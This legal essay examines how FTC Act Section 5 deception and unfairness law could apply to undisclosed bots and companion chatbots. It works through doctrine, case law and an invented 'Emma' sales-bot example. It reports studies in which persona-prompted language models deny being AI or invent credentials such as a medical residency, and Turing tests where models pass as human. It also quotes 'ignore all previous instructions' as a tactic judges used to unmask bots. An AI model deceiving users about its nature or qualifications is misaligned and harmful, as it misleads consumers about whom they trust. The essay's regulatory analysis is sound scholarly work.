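# Unfair and Deceptive Practice Law as a Basis for Federal Regulation of Chatbots and Bots

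## Section 5 of the FTC Act and the problem of undisclosed bots

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general consumer protection provision of United States federal law, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Congress wrote the ban broadly and named no technology, which leaves open how far it applies to bots, software that acts or communicates online by itself. Some bots pass as people, and consumers spend money or hand over information because they believe they are dealing with a person. Some chatbots, the bots that converse in text or speech, may also mislead or manipulate users who know they are talking to software.

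A 2015 lawsuit against Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, illustrates the first problem. According to *Fembots and False Advertising*, a note on the case by the law firm Kelley Drye, the plaintiff said that claims about how many women were active on the site had lured him into spending money. He then received messages that seemed to come from women, and he had to buy credits to keep the conversations going. He later came to believe that no women had written to him and that the company had been running "fembots" behind fake profiles. These were allegations, not findings, and much of the account relied on a journalist's report.

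Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the man sued under Maryland's Consumer Protection Act, one of the state laws modelled on Section 5 that lawyers call little FTC Acts. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising. The games company Skillz did so, alleging that its rival Papaya falsely advertised all its players as human. According to *Bots and False Advertising*, a federal court in New York found no expressly false statement in Papaya's advertising, but held that words such as "players" and "individuals" might imply human opponents, which was enough for the claim to go forward. Neither case decides anything about Section 5, but both involve the complaint the FTC would have to make, that people paid for human company or human competition and got software.

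### Kinds of bot

Even a simple bot can cause this problem. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on California's 2018 bot law, defines bots as automation programs and notes that many chatbots work by pattern matching, in which a programmer writes rules that pair likely inputs with replies. ELIZA, a conversation program from the mid-1960s, worked this way. According to the comment, all bots act for a human controller. This makes consumer law easier to apply, because Section 5 binds companies and people, and nobody has to decide whether software can lie.

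Social media bots are automated accounts that post, follow and comment. They usually have a screen name, a photograph and a short biography, as a person would, and businesses often use them to make a product or seller look more popular than it is. Some people mistake invented personas for real people. The watchdog group Truth in Advertising, in *What Happens When Human Marketers Are Replaced but Human Viewers Are Not*, cites a 2019 study in which 42 percent of respondents said they had followed a virtual influencer (a digitally created character who promotes products) without knowing it. In a study published in 2023, 32 percent of participants mistook a virtual influencer for a human and another 29 percent could not tell. These figures are only indirect evidence about bots, because human staff write the posts of many virtual influencers, so the studies measure how often people believe a fictional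 person is real rather than how often they fail to notice automation.

Customer-service and sales chatbots talk to one customer at a time about a company's products. *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (2005), by Valerie Steeves and Ian Kerr, reproduces a conversation with Nicole, an early example that the firm NativeMinds used to sell its own software. Nicole's first message disclosed that it was a "virtual representative". A sales chatbot can therefore be open about what it is, so if a bot is undisclosed, meaning that its audience is not told it is not a person, someone has chosen not to disclose it.

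Companion chatbots maintain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. Steeves and Kerr described an early example, ELLEgirlBuddy, an instant-messaging bot for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*. Its programmers gave it the persona of a red-haired sixteen-year-old in San Francisco with a favorite color, a crush on a kickboxing instructor and worries about body image. It mixed these personal details with recommendations for the magazine. The company behind it, ActiveBuddy, wanted users to trust a bot's recommendations as they would a friend's, and Steeves and Kerr summed up the business model as "virtual trust through virtual friendship". More recently, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) objects to companies that place advertising inside conversations users experience as intimate, and treats the practice as a consumer protection matter. The FTC's staff raised a similar concern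 in guidance to businesses, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, which called offering bots that perform as if human "a deliberate design choice" and warned that it carries a risk of manipulation, especially for children. Users of companion chatbots mostly know they are talking to a bot, so a rule against pretending to be human does little to protect them.

The last kind is the agent that shops, negotiates or makes bookings for its owner, dealing with other people and other software. In 1999 Kerr, a Canadian law professor, wrote about contracts made by such software. He argued against treating the software as a legal person and proposed applying the ordinary law of agency, which covers one party acting on another's behalf. These agents complicate the analysis because the person who may be misled is often not the developer's customer, as when a shopkeeper takes a call from someone's booking agent.

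### What Section 5 forbids

Section 5 separately prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

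Failing to disclose a risk can be unfair under Section 5 without being deceptive. *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* (2003), by J. Howard Beales, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection in the early 2000s, recounts a case in which International Harvester had not told buyers that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel, with a risk of explosion. The FTC found no deception, because selling a tractor implies that it is fit for use, and these tractors were, with an accident rate below 0.001 percent. But it held that the failure to warn was unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

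Beales treats deception as a subset of unfairness in which the FTC can skip weighing benefits against harms, because lies about things that matter to buyers almost never have benefits worth weighing. If the FTC can show that a company led people to believe they were dealing with a human, it need not consider what the bot did for them. If users knew it was a bot and the complaint is that it exploited them, the FTC can skip the weighing only if the bot or its seller misled them about something else. Otherwise, it must weigh the harms against the benefits, including any comfort or convenience users got.

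### How the tests took their present form

The original 1914 statute covered only "unfair methods of competition", and Congress added unfair or deceptive acts in 1938. For a quarter of a century, the FTC made little effort to distinguish unfair acts from deceptive ones. In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarette advertising, it listed three factors for unfairness: whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. The list had little effect until the Supreme Court cited it in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972).

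That case concerned trading stamps, which shops gave to customers to collect and exchange for goods. The FTC had held in 1968 that the largest trading stamp company was violating Section 5. Justice Byron White, writing for all seven justices who took part, sent the case back to the agency. The FTC did not get its order, but the opinion was more useful to it than the order would have been. White compared the FTC to a court of equity, free to consider public values beyond the antitrust laws, and quoted the 1964 factors with apparent approval. The Court did not explain how to combine the factors, and the FTC took the view that any one of them was enough.

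The FTC then tried to write rules on that basis. The damaging proposal came in 1978 and concerned advertising to children. Accounts of its scope differ. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes a proposal to limit television ads for sugary foods in children's programs, while Beales describes an attempt to ban all advertising directed to children on the grounds that it was immoral and unscrupulous. *The Washington Post* wrote in an editorial that the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny". The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had meanwhile suggested that unfairness might also cover tax cheating, pollution and the employment of illegal immigrants.

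Congress reacted strongly and at one point withheld funds, which closed the FTC for several days. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, describes how the industries under scrutiny targeted the agency's three-year authorization bill, where it was most vulnerable, and persuaded Congress to cut back its authority over funerals, product standards and advertising to children. Congress also barred the FTC from basing new rules restricting advertising on unfairness, and did not reauthorize the agency for fourteen years. Beales presents these events as deserved punishment, but the sequence does not depend on his sympathies, and it helps explain why the FTC has been wary of unfairness ever since.

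The FTC responded by narrowing its own power. In a December 1980 letter to two senators, which Pertschuk himself signed, it made unjustified consumer injury the main test of unfairness and set out the three conditions that still apply. It dropped the "unethical or unscrupulous" factor, reasoning that such conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy anyway. It kept public policy as a possible basis for action, though mostly as evidence of injury. When Congress finally reauthorized the FTC in 1994, it wrote the injury test into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), and allowed public policy to count as evidence but not as an independent basis for finding a practice unfair.

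The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to a House committee chairman, over the dissents of Pertschuk and one other commissioner. FTC Chairman James Miller had wanted Congress to define deception in the statute, but three of his colleagues thought that unnecessary. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994 but has never done the same for deception, so the agency has more room to offer new readings of deception, subject to the courts. On July 1, 2026, it proposed one such reading, a policy statement under which AI developers would likely deceive consumers by steering a model's answers, without disclosure, toward objectives that users do not expect. In a Techdirt article that month, Keith Fentonmiller attacked the proposal and repeated the "nanny" criticism made of the FTC in 1978.

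### From Kerr to Hartzog

Lawyers were slow to connect this body of law with bots. Kerr came close in *Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce* (2004), a study of the automated sales agents of the time. He wrote that programmers can simulate familiarity and create an illusion of friendship, sometimes to misdirect consumers. He charged that some online businesses were using cognitive science "to garner trust where no such trust is warranted". That describes the harm well, and customers can trust a bot too much even when they know it is a machine. But Kerr's legal argument was mainly about privacy. He argued that consumers who chat with a friendly bot give away personal information without really choosing to, which undermines the consent that data protection law requires.

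Eleven years later, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor then at Samford University, brought the argument to American consumer protection law. His *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) quoted Kerr's warning and called it "squarely a consumer protection issue". Hartzog used "robot" loosely enough to include software, and one of his examples was bots on the dating app Tinder. They posed as single people, opened with small talk and then urged users to download a phone game through a link whose address looked like Tinder's own. Another bot got users' credit card numbers by asking them to "verify" themselves for a webcam service.

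Hartzog thought cases like these were fairly easy because the FTC has always pursued scams. He was much less sure about what he called nudgebots, machines that influence people by exploiting their emotions. He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that a family has owned for years and grown fond of. It sputters, looks up with round eyes and tells its owner that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Nobody in the family thinks the vacuum is a person. Hartzog called this the murkiest area for the FTC, since exploiting an emotional attachment is harder to identify than a lie, and writing a consistent rule about it is harder still. He also raised the reverse of the undisclosed bot, in which a person secretly operates a machine that appears to run itself. People may tell such a machine things they would never tell a human.

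Hartzog's larger claim was that the FTC should take the lead on these issues, partly because Section 5 is not tied to a medium. The agency moved from print to radio to television without needing a new statute each time. It also has a century of decisions on disclosure, endorsements, exaggerated sales talk and product demonstrations, which it could apply to robots without much controversy. Hartzog and Daniel Solove had argued earlier that the FTC's complaints and settlements in privacy cases work much like judge-made law, because the agency stays consistent with them and practitioners treat them as precedent.

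Hartzog also favored the FTC for its gradual, cooperative approach to regulation. The agency first encouraged self-regulation of the early internet and tightened its oversight later. He wanted it to treat robots the same way, requiring disclosure before imposing outright bans and bringing individual cases before writing general rules. He expected it to borrow industry standards where good ones exist, as it had done for data security, so that the law would change as practice did. The FTC was also used to sharing jurisdiction, having worked with the Food and Drug Administration on advertising for more than forty years. Hartzog acknowledged that it has no authority over non-profit organizations, common carriers, or consumers who harm each other outside commerce.

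Some of these virtues look less attractive for undisclosed bots. Hartzog saw it as a strength that the FTC brought only ten to fifteen privacy complaints a year, mostly against egregious conduct, because this left a young industry room to grow. The same restraint would leave most companies that pass off software as staff with little to fear. Deference to industry also works less well here, because the FTC could draw on detailed technical standards for data security but had nothing comparable on when a bot must identify itself.

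Margot Kaminski, also a law professor, reviewed the article for Jotwell in September 2015. She admired it as a guide to what the FTC could do but thought the picture "a little too rosy". Hartzog had said little about the agency's critics, some of whom say its settlements are arbitrary and give companies too little notice of what the law requires. She pointed to the hotel company Wyndham's challenge to the FTC's power over data security, which she described as pending, although the Third Circuit had ruled for the FTC that August. She also saw a conflict between the FTC's reliance on required notices and the growing First Amendment protection for commercial speech.

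Kaminski's main objection was to asking which agency is best placed to handle the consumer protection issues that robots raise. The answer to that question will be the consumer protection agency, while a question about injuries or intellectual property would lead to a different body. The question also leaves out people the FTC does not protect, such as, in her example, a visitor to the consumer's house. She concluded that regulating robots would take many regulators and that calling one of them the best might be counterproductive.

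Hartzog and Kaminski disagree less than this suggests. Hartzog never wanted the FTC to act alone. He noted that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can ban "abusive" as well as unfair conduct in consumer finance, might be better equipped in some settings to deal with companies that exploit attachment to a machine. Kaminski's point about the question also has less force for undisclosed bots than for robots in general. A man who buys credits to write to a woman who does not exist has an ordinary consumer complaint, and a consumer protection agency is the natural place to take it. Her point is much stronger for the shopkeeper on the phone with somebody else's automated agent, or for voters reading automated posts that sell nothing.

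## When an undisclosed bot is a deceptive practice

To show that an undisclosed bot is deceptive, the FTC must prove three elements: the message is likely to mislead, a consumer who took it that way was being reasonable, and the point was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) explains how the agency decides each one. The case is strong when a man pays to write to a bot posing as a woman, and much weaker when a shopper gets a correct answer from an unlabelled chat window.

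### Likelihood, intent and the reasonable consumer

The FTC does not need to show that a bot actually misled a customer, because a likelihood of misleading people is enough. It also does not need to show that the company intended to mislead anyone, as the agency noted in *International Harvester Co* (1984). This matters for bots because a company may never have decided that its bot should pass as a person. It can license a language model, give it a name and a friendly manner, and discover months later that the bot has been talking to customers as if it were human. California's 2018 bot law is narrower on this point. It applies only to someone who uses a bot to "knowingly deceive" a person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024).

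Intent is still useful evidence. If a seller meant to convey a particular message, the FTC presumes that consumers who took it that way were reasonable, and it infers that the message mattered to them. An internal memo recommending a human name for a bot because customers spend more when they think they are dealing with a person would be strong evidence for two of the three elements.

The reasonable consumer is an ordinary person and can be wrong. The FTC will not hold a company responsible for outlandish interpretations, and its example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. It also considers the whole transaction, so if a bot's photograph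 and first name suggest that it is human, a sentence in the terms of service may not correct that impression.

Reasonableness applies to how people understand a claim, not to whether they should have believed it. In the FTC's example, a reasonable consumer would take an express claim to cure baldness literally, and the agency would not ask whether relying on it was sensible. A company whose bot says it is human therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that a smarter customer would have had doubts.

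### Four ways to leave the impression of a person

A bot that says it is human makes a false express claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so the claim is probably deceptive unless the company can rebut that presumption.

Bots more often imply that they are human than say so outright. A first name alone is weak evidence of an implied claim, since people don't generally mistake Siri or Alexa for human staff. A photograph of a woman in a headset is stronger evidence, and a job title or a remark about the traffic is stronger still. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the material itself. When it can't, it turns to surveys, experts or customer testimony.

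Typing delays are a less obvious cue. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, delayed every message from the language models to help them pass as people. Each delay was at least a second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply and extra time to imitate reading and thinking. A company could defend such delays by saying that paragraphs which appear instantly are unpleasant to read, which will sometimes be true, but it would have more trouble justifying a line that reads "Emma is typing".

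Silence is the hardest case, and in *International Harvester* the FTC described two situations in which an omission is deceptive. The first is a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it leaves out relevant facts. Advertisements for Geritol, an iron and vitamin tonic, said it could reduce tiredness but omitted that most tiredness has other causes. The second is silence that, in context, implies something false. A seller who offers an apparently new television tube implies that it contains no used parts, and a publisher who sells a book implies that it is complete. The agency also imagined an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour. Its maker would have to disclose that limit because buyers assume any car can reach 55.

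Any other failure to disclose is what the FTC calls a pure omission, in which the seller says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. The FTC does not treat a pure omission as deceptive, even though some buyers may hold a false belief that the seller could easily correct. It reasoned that buyers can be wrong about an endless number of things, including the sodium in canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and that an advertisement addressing all of them would be unreadable. It also reasoned that pure omissions do not usually reflect a deliberate act by the seller, so the agency cannot assume that forcing disclosure would do more good than harm. The FTC can still challenge a pure omission as unfair, as it did with the tractors.

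The courts had already set limits of this kind. The D.C. Circuit's *Alberty et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950) concerned iron tablets sold as a remedy for lassitude. The FTC wanted the advertisements to include an additional, unflattering statement. The court refused because the agency had not found that omitting it was misleading, given either the advertisements' claims or the effects of taking the tablets.

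An unlabelled chat window on a shop's website, with no name and no picture, may or may not be deceptive, depending on whether a chat window by itself leads people to believe that a person is at the other end. In the early 2000s it arguably did. That is harder to claim now that so many shops use bots, although a phone call probably still creates that expectation. The FTC would need evidence of what customers assume. In a 1976 case, *Leonard Porter*, its staff argued that tourists in Alaska would assume unmarked craft goods were handmade by Alaska Natives. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this. They did not demand elaborate proof, as the FTC later pointed out, but they wanted more evidence than the goods themselves.

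The FTC's reasons for tolerating pure omissions do not fit bots well. A company deliberately puts a bot in its chat window, knows in advance that it is a bot, and can say so in five words. The FTC could start from these differences if it wanted to extend the law. Under current law, though, it must either show that the silence conveyed something false or charge the company with an unfair practice.

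A company's legal position is weakest when its bot denies being a machine to a customer who asks. The denial is an express false statement, and by asking, the customer has shown that the answer matters to them. A dodge such as "what a funny question!" is closer to a half-truth, but it still withholds the fact that the customer is talking to a bot when they most need to know it.

### How often models deny it

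Companies cannot assume that a model will disclose that it is an AI when asked. For *Disclosure By Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models whether they were human or AI. They phrased the question 20 ways and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before customers use it. Including repeats, they ran 7,000 text exchanges per model.

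Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when the prompt said only to be a helpful assistant, although Hume's EVI did so far less often. The rate fell below 50 percent for most models when the prompt gave them the persona of a 20-year-old woman called Jane, and an instruction to stay in character lowered it further. When the prompt included an instruction never to say it was AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5 percent of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before the prompts that forbade disclosure still left the rate below 25 percent.

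The Jane result matters most for Section 5 because that prompt did not ask the model to hide anything. A company that writes a similar persona for its sales agent, without intending to deceive anyone, may end up with a bot that fails to give a straight answer half the time, and its good intentions are no defense. Gausen and colleagues counted evasive replies as failures along with outright lies, so the share of flat denials is lower than the headline figures suggest. They also asked only one question, in English, with no conversation before it, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were old by late 2026. Newer models may give straight answers more often, but a company would have to test its own bot with its own prompt to know.

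In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the identity of a human professional, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. With no persona, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of answers. With a professional persona, they did so in 36 percent on average, from 60 percent as a financial advisor to 24 percent as a neurosurgeon. Some models with the neurosurgeon persona described their medical school and residency.

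None of these questions asked whether the speaker was an AI, so failing to mention it was not in itself a lie. But an invented residency is a false statement about qualifications on a matter of health, and the FTC presumes that health claims are material. Diep also tested a remedy on the neurosurgeon persona. The instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 23 to 67 percent, while "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26. Specific wording helped, but a third of the answers still kept up the pretense.

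### What customers assume, and whether they can tell

Most customers never ask whether they are talking to a bot, so whether an undisclosed bot is deceptive usually depends on what they assume. The FTC considers how familiar the public is with a product, and the public is now very familiar with chatbots. If almost all customers assume that the chat box on a retailer's website is software, leaving it unlabelled misleads very few of them. However, customers can no longer rely on stilted replies to recognize a bot.

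The best evidence on the second point comes from Turing tests, in which people exchange messages with a hidden partner and try to work out whether it is a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave participants five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people to be human only 67 percent of the time.

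In 2025 the same researchers ran the harder version that Turing proposed. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes and then said which was the human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and analyzed 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, never ends a sentence with a period and does not try very hard to seem human. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human, as Jones and Bergen reported it. Random guessing would produce 50 percent.

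| System | Students | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA (1960s program) | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person about three times in four. It did much worse without the persona, which supports treating a bot's name and personality as part of what a company represents to its customers. Neither knowledge of language models nor daily chatbot use reliably helped the judges. The most effective tactics were saying something bizarre or typing a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few customers would try when returning a product. Judges asked directly about being human in only 19 percent of games, even though their task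 was to identify the human.

These judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. A customer asking about a late parcel is paying much less attention. If a bot with a persona can fool the judges, its owner can hardly argue that customers should have noticed. But the tests do not measure what people believe when nobody has raised the question. Someone who could not tell a bot from a person may still assume that the chat window is a bot, and that person is not deceived. A survey of the company's own customers would therefore serve the FTC better than a Turing test.

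Later work has strengthened the result for text. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular individuals, summarizes the studies since 2023 as showing that language models can convincingly pass as human in conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found that a leading model passed even in Finland, where the small language and the need for local knowledge might have exposed it. Some judges who knew the culture well still guessed wrong because they had outdated ideas of what AI can do. This is a plausible mistake for a reasonable consumer. Someone whose idea of a chatbot comes from the clumsy ones of a few years ago will take a fluent, witty reply as a sign of a person, even while knowing that chatbots exist.

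In 2025, voice systems still usually failed to pass as human. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in short spoken conversations with nine voice systems and played the recordings to 397 listeners, who made 2,968 judgments. Listeners took the systems for human between 7 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the system. They recognized real people as human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well enough, but their rhythm was too regular, and they seldom breathed audibly or said "um".

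Familiarity with AI helped listeners in this experiment, unlike in the text experiments. Those most familiar with it were right 79 percent of the time and the least familiar 64 percent. The data end in September 2025, so they are poor evidence about voice systems at the end of 2026. Even in 2025, a system that a quarter of listeners mistook for a person could arguably have misled a significant minority. The listeners were also expecting machines, while someone answering an ordinary phone call may not be.

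### Whether it matters who is selling

Materiality is easy to show when the service being sold is contact with other people. The FTC presumes that information about the central characteristics of a product or service is material, and the other people are the central characteristic of a dating site. The law firm Perkins Coie warned companies that undisclosed bots are especially risky in services people value for human contact. The firm also described a suit against the weight-loss app Noom, whose customers alleged that it had promised human coaches and supplied bots. Noom settled for $56 million, but the customers had several other complaints, so the figure does not measure the value of the bot claim alone.

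The harder question is whether it matters that the seller is software when the product and price are as described. A company would argue that it doesn't, because the buyer of a refrigerator gets the same refrigerator either way and shoppers rarely ask whether the person on the phone is an employee or a contractor. The FTC accepts that a difference between products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice. It has also said that it will consider carefully before bringing a case over something inexpensive that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves. Hartzog called robots that lie "decepticons" but thought that not all of them break the law. A modest amount of inaccuracy is accepted in commerce, and he compared many misleading robots to a salesperson who reads a customer's cues and adjusts the pitch.

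As a general rule, this argument conflicts with long-settled law. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), a television commercial appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the material was actually sand on plexiglass. The US Supreme Court held that it is deceptive to misrepresent any fact that materially induces a purchase, and that the fake demonstration qualified. The objection in that case was to how the company persuaded buyers, which is also the objection to an undisclosed sales bot.

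The preference for a human does not have to be sensible either. In *Mohawk Refining v. FTC* (1959, available on Justia), a company did not tell buyers that its motor oil did not come from crude oil. The appeals court quoted an earlier Supreme Court case on mislabelled lumber, which held that "the public is entitled to get what it chooses", even if it chooses out of caprice or ignorance. The FTC likewise takes consumers' preferences as given, and has cited with approval a legal treatise's remark that ordinary people care about many things for more or less sentimental reasons.

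Customers also have practical reasons to care who is selling. A recommendation from a person suggests that someone who has dealt with other customers has thought about this one. Many people find it awkward to turn down a person who has just spent ten minutes helping them, and they may volunteer things about their health or finances that they would not type into a form. Material effects include conduct other than buying, so these disclosures count too. In a 2015 policy statement, printed in the Federal Register (2016), the FTC similarly applied the 1983 test to advertisements disguised as news articles, reasoning that readers give a message different weight once they know a seller is behind it.

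Gausen and colleagues cite research in which people responded socially to synthetic voices even though they knew the voices were artificial. A friendly bot would therefore still exert some of its pressure if it were clearly labeled. Deception law does not reach that part of the pressure because it does not come from a false belief.

A bot's identity is probably material in some sales but not in others. It probably does not matter to a customer tracking a parcel. It is more likely to matter when the bot gives advice, when the customer cannot easily check that advice, or when the company has worked to make the bot seem human. Such work suggests that the bot's apparent humanity affects customers, because companies do not usually pay for features that have no effect on them.

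### An invented example: "Emma"

A hypothetical company sells water filters by subscription. The chat agent on its website is a language model called "Emma", shown with a photograph of a smiling woman, and the company does not disclose on the page that Emma is software. A customer asks which filter fits her tap, and Emma answers correctly. Emma then says, "I'd really go for the service plan, it's only $60 a year." The plan exists, costs $60 and covers what the company says it covers.

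Emma's name, photograph and chatty first-person style together imply that a member of staff is giving advice. Suppose the FTC surveys 10,000 customers who bought the plan and finds that 3,500 of them thought Emma was a person. The company's defense that everybody knows these things are bots would fail even though most customers were not misled, because 35 percent is a significant minority and their reading of the page was reasonable.

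Materiality depends on what those 3,500 customers would have done had they known. If 1,400 say they would have turned the plan down, the false impression led to $84,000 in sales and the FTC has a good case. If nearly all say they would have bought it anyway, the case is weak, unless the company's own documents show that it chose the photograph to make customers trust the advice.

Small changes to these facts would change the FTC's case considerably. If the company removes the name and the photograph and leaves a box marked "Chat", the FTC must again prove what customers infer from the company's silence. If a customer asks whether Emma is real and Emma answers, "Yes, I'm in our Denver office!", the statement is express and false, and the agency hardly needs the survey. If Emma says that she has had the plan for two years and it has paid for itself, that is a false claim about the plan as well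 as about Emma. It could mislead even a customer who had never wondered who was typing.

A notice at the checkout that Emma is an AI assistant might come too late. In *Carter Products v. FTC* (1951), reproduced on vLex, a deodorant maker argued that the directions on the jar made up for what its advertisements had left out. The Seventh Circuit held that a seller breaks the law by securing the first contact through deception, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. That rule fits Emma imperfectly, since the customer came to the website on her own, wanting a filter. But she already had the false impression when Emma recommended the plan, and a customer who has made up her mind may not reconsider her reasons because of a line of text beside the payment button. If the same notice had appeared in plain type above Emma's first message, the FTC would have no case about identity and would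 have to find something wrong with the plan or the way Emma sold it.

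## FTC cases against fake profiles, fake followers and fake messages

No court has decided a case like Emma's under Section 5. The closest cases are a series the FTC brought, starting in 2014, against companies that used or sold fake people: women on dating sites, followers on social media, and friends on messaging apps. Of the six most relevant cases, five settled and one appears to be still open. Only one court has ruled on charges about the fakes themselves, and it ruled against the FTC.

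### Fakes the company made

The FTC brought its first action against an online dating service, the English company JDI Dating, in October 2014. The FTC said JDI used computer-generated profiles to make people think they were hearing from "real love interests". Joining was free, but users had to buy a membership at $10 to $30 a month to answer messages. One fake profile described HeidiHi from Arlington Heights as an easygoing woman who loved sporting events.

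JDI called these profiles "Virtual Cupids." According to Mondaq's *FTC Settles Lawsuit With Popular Online Dating Service*, each one carried a small icon, but JDI never told users what the icon meant. The FTC alleged that the profiles were deceptive. It also charged JDI with renewing memberships without consent, partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew automatically. JDI settled, agreeing to pay $616,165 in refunds and to stop using fake profiles to sell memberships.

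Ashley Madison, the site in the Maryland lawsuit over "fembots", settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia in December 2016. The site had advertised "thousands of women" in the user's city, although men held about 16 million of its 19 million US profiles. Kelley Drye's *One Less Regulator Affair for AshleyMadison.com* puts the number of fake female profiles, which Ashley Madison called "engager profiles", at 24,414.

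Accounts differ on how automated Ashley Madison's fake female profiles were. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Investigation of Ashley Madison by FTC and State AGs Ends in Settlement* (2016) calls them "fembots", while the FTC described profiles that staff created and used to write to customers as if they were real members. The difference did not affect the charge that the company had misrepresented who was writing. The FTC pleaded that misrepresentation as deception and the site's poor data security as unfairness.

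The operator paid about $1.7 million, half to the FTC and half to the states. The FTC's chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, said the agency had suspended about 90 percent of the full penalty because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt, according to CyberScoop's *Ashley Madison owners agree to pay $1.6M for lax cybersecurity*. Fortune (2016) reported that the operator neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

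The NGL case involved software more clearly. NGL Labs ran an app on which users posted a prompt, such as "Send me anonymous messages!", and friends could answer anonymously. Fewer than 1,000 people downloaded it in its first six months. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed jointly with the Los Angeles District Attorney, alleged that NGL then began answering the prompts itself, using software that automatically sent messages such as "I know what you did" and "are you straight?" from a stock of more than 1,000. A button under each message offered to reveal the sender and led to a subscription costing up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers got hints, such as the sender's type of phone, but never a name, and some of the hints were false.

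In text messages the FTC had, NGL's founders noted that users in non-English-speaking countries were more likely to abandon the app because the messages came in the wrong language and were obviously fake. This suggests that users cared whether a friend had written to them, which bears on materiality, although a stream of messages in a foreign language would probably drive users away anyway. The FTC also linked the fake messages to a surge of millions of downloads in June and July 2022. That evidence is weaker, because NGL was recruiting popular high-school students to promote the app around the same time.

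In August 2022 NGL added a line to its fake messages saying that they came from "team NGL". One founder, Joao Figueiredo, wrote that people read the line and "don't think 'this is an automated message' or 'it's a bot'". His remark would make it hard for NGL to argue that the label had cured the deception.

The deception count covered the fake messages, the false promise to identify senders and false claims about AI moderation. A separate unfairness count covered the marketing of an anonymous messaging app to children and teenagers, and did not depend on the fake messages. In the settlement the FTC announced in July 2024, NGL and its founders agreed to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty to the District Attorney's office. They also agreed to keep under-18s off the app and to stop misrepresenting who sends messages on any app.

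Sendit worked in much the same way on a larger scale. The Justice Department sued its operator, Iconic Hearts, and its founder, Hunter Rice, in September 2025, after the FTC's three commissioners voted unanimously to refer the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the company sent its users about 279 million fake messages between early 2021 and late 2024, drawn from a stock of more than 175 messages. Many of the recipients were children or teenagers, and some of the messages were sexual.

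In a test described in the complaint, a user posted a prompt privately, so that no real person could see it, and received three flirtatious messages anyway. The user then paid for a subscription to find out who had sent them and got the same hint for all three, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. The government also alleged that in February 2022 Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its store, that Rice responded by promising that real people would send all the messages, and that the fake messages continued.

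The complaint includes a deception count over "the nature and origin" of the messages. Unlike the earlier cases, it also alleges that the company's own fake messages were unfair, in a count limited to children and teenagers. The government argues that users could not avoid paying because they did not know the messages were fake, and that tricking people into subscriptions benefits nobody. If deception is a subset of unfairness, as Beales argued, this second count adds little when the messages are false. But it gives the government another route if a court finds the deception count defective.

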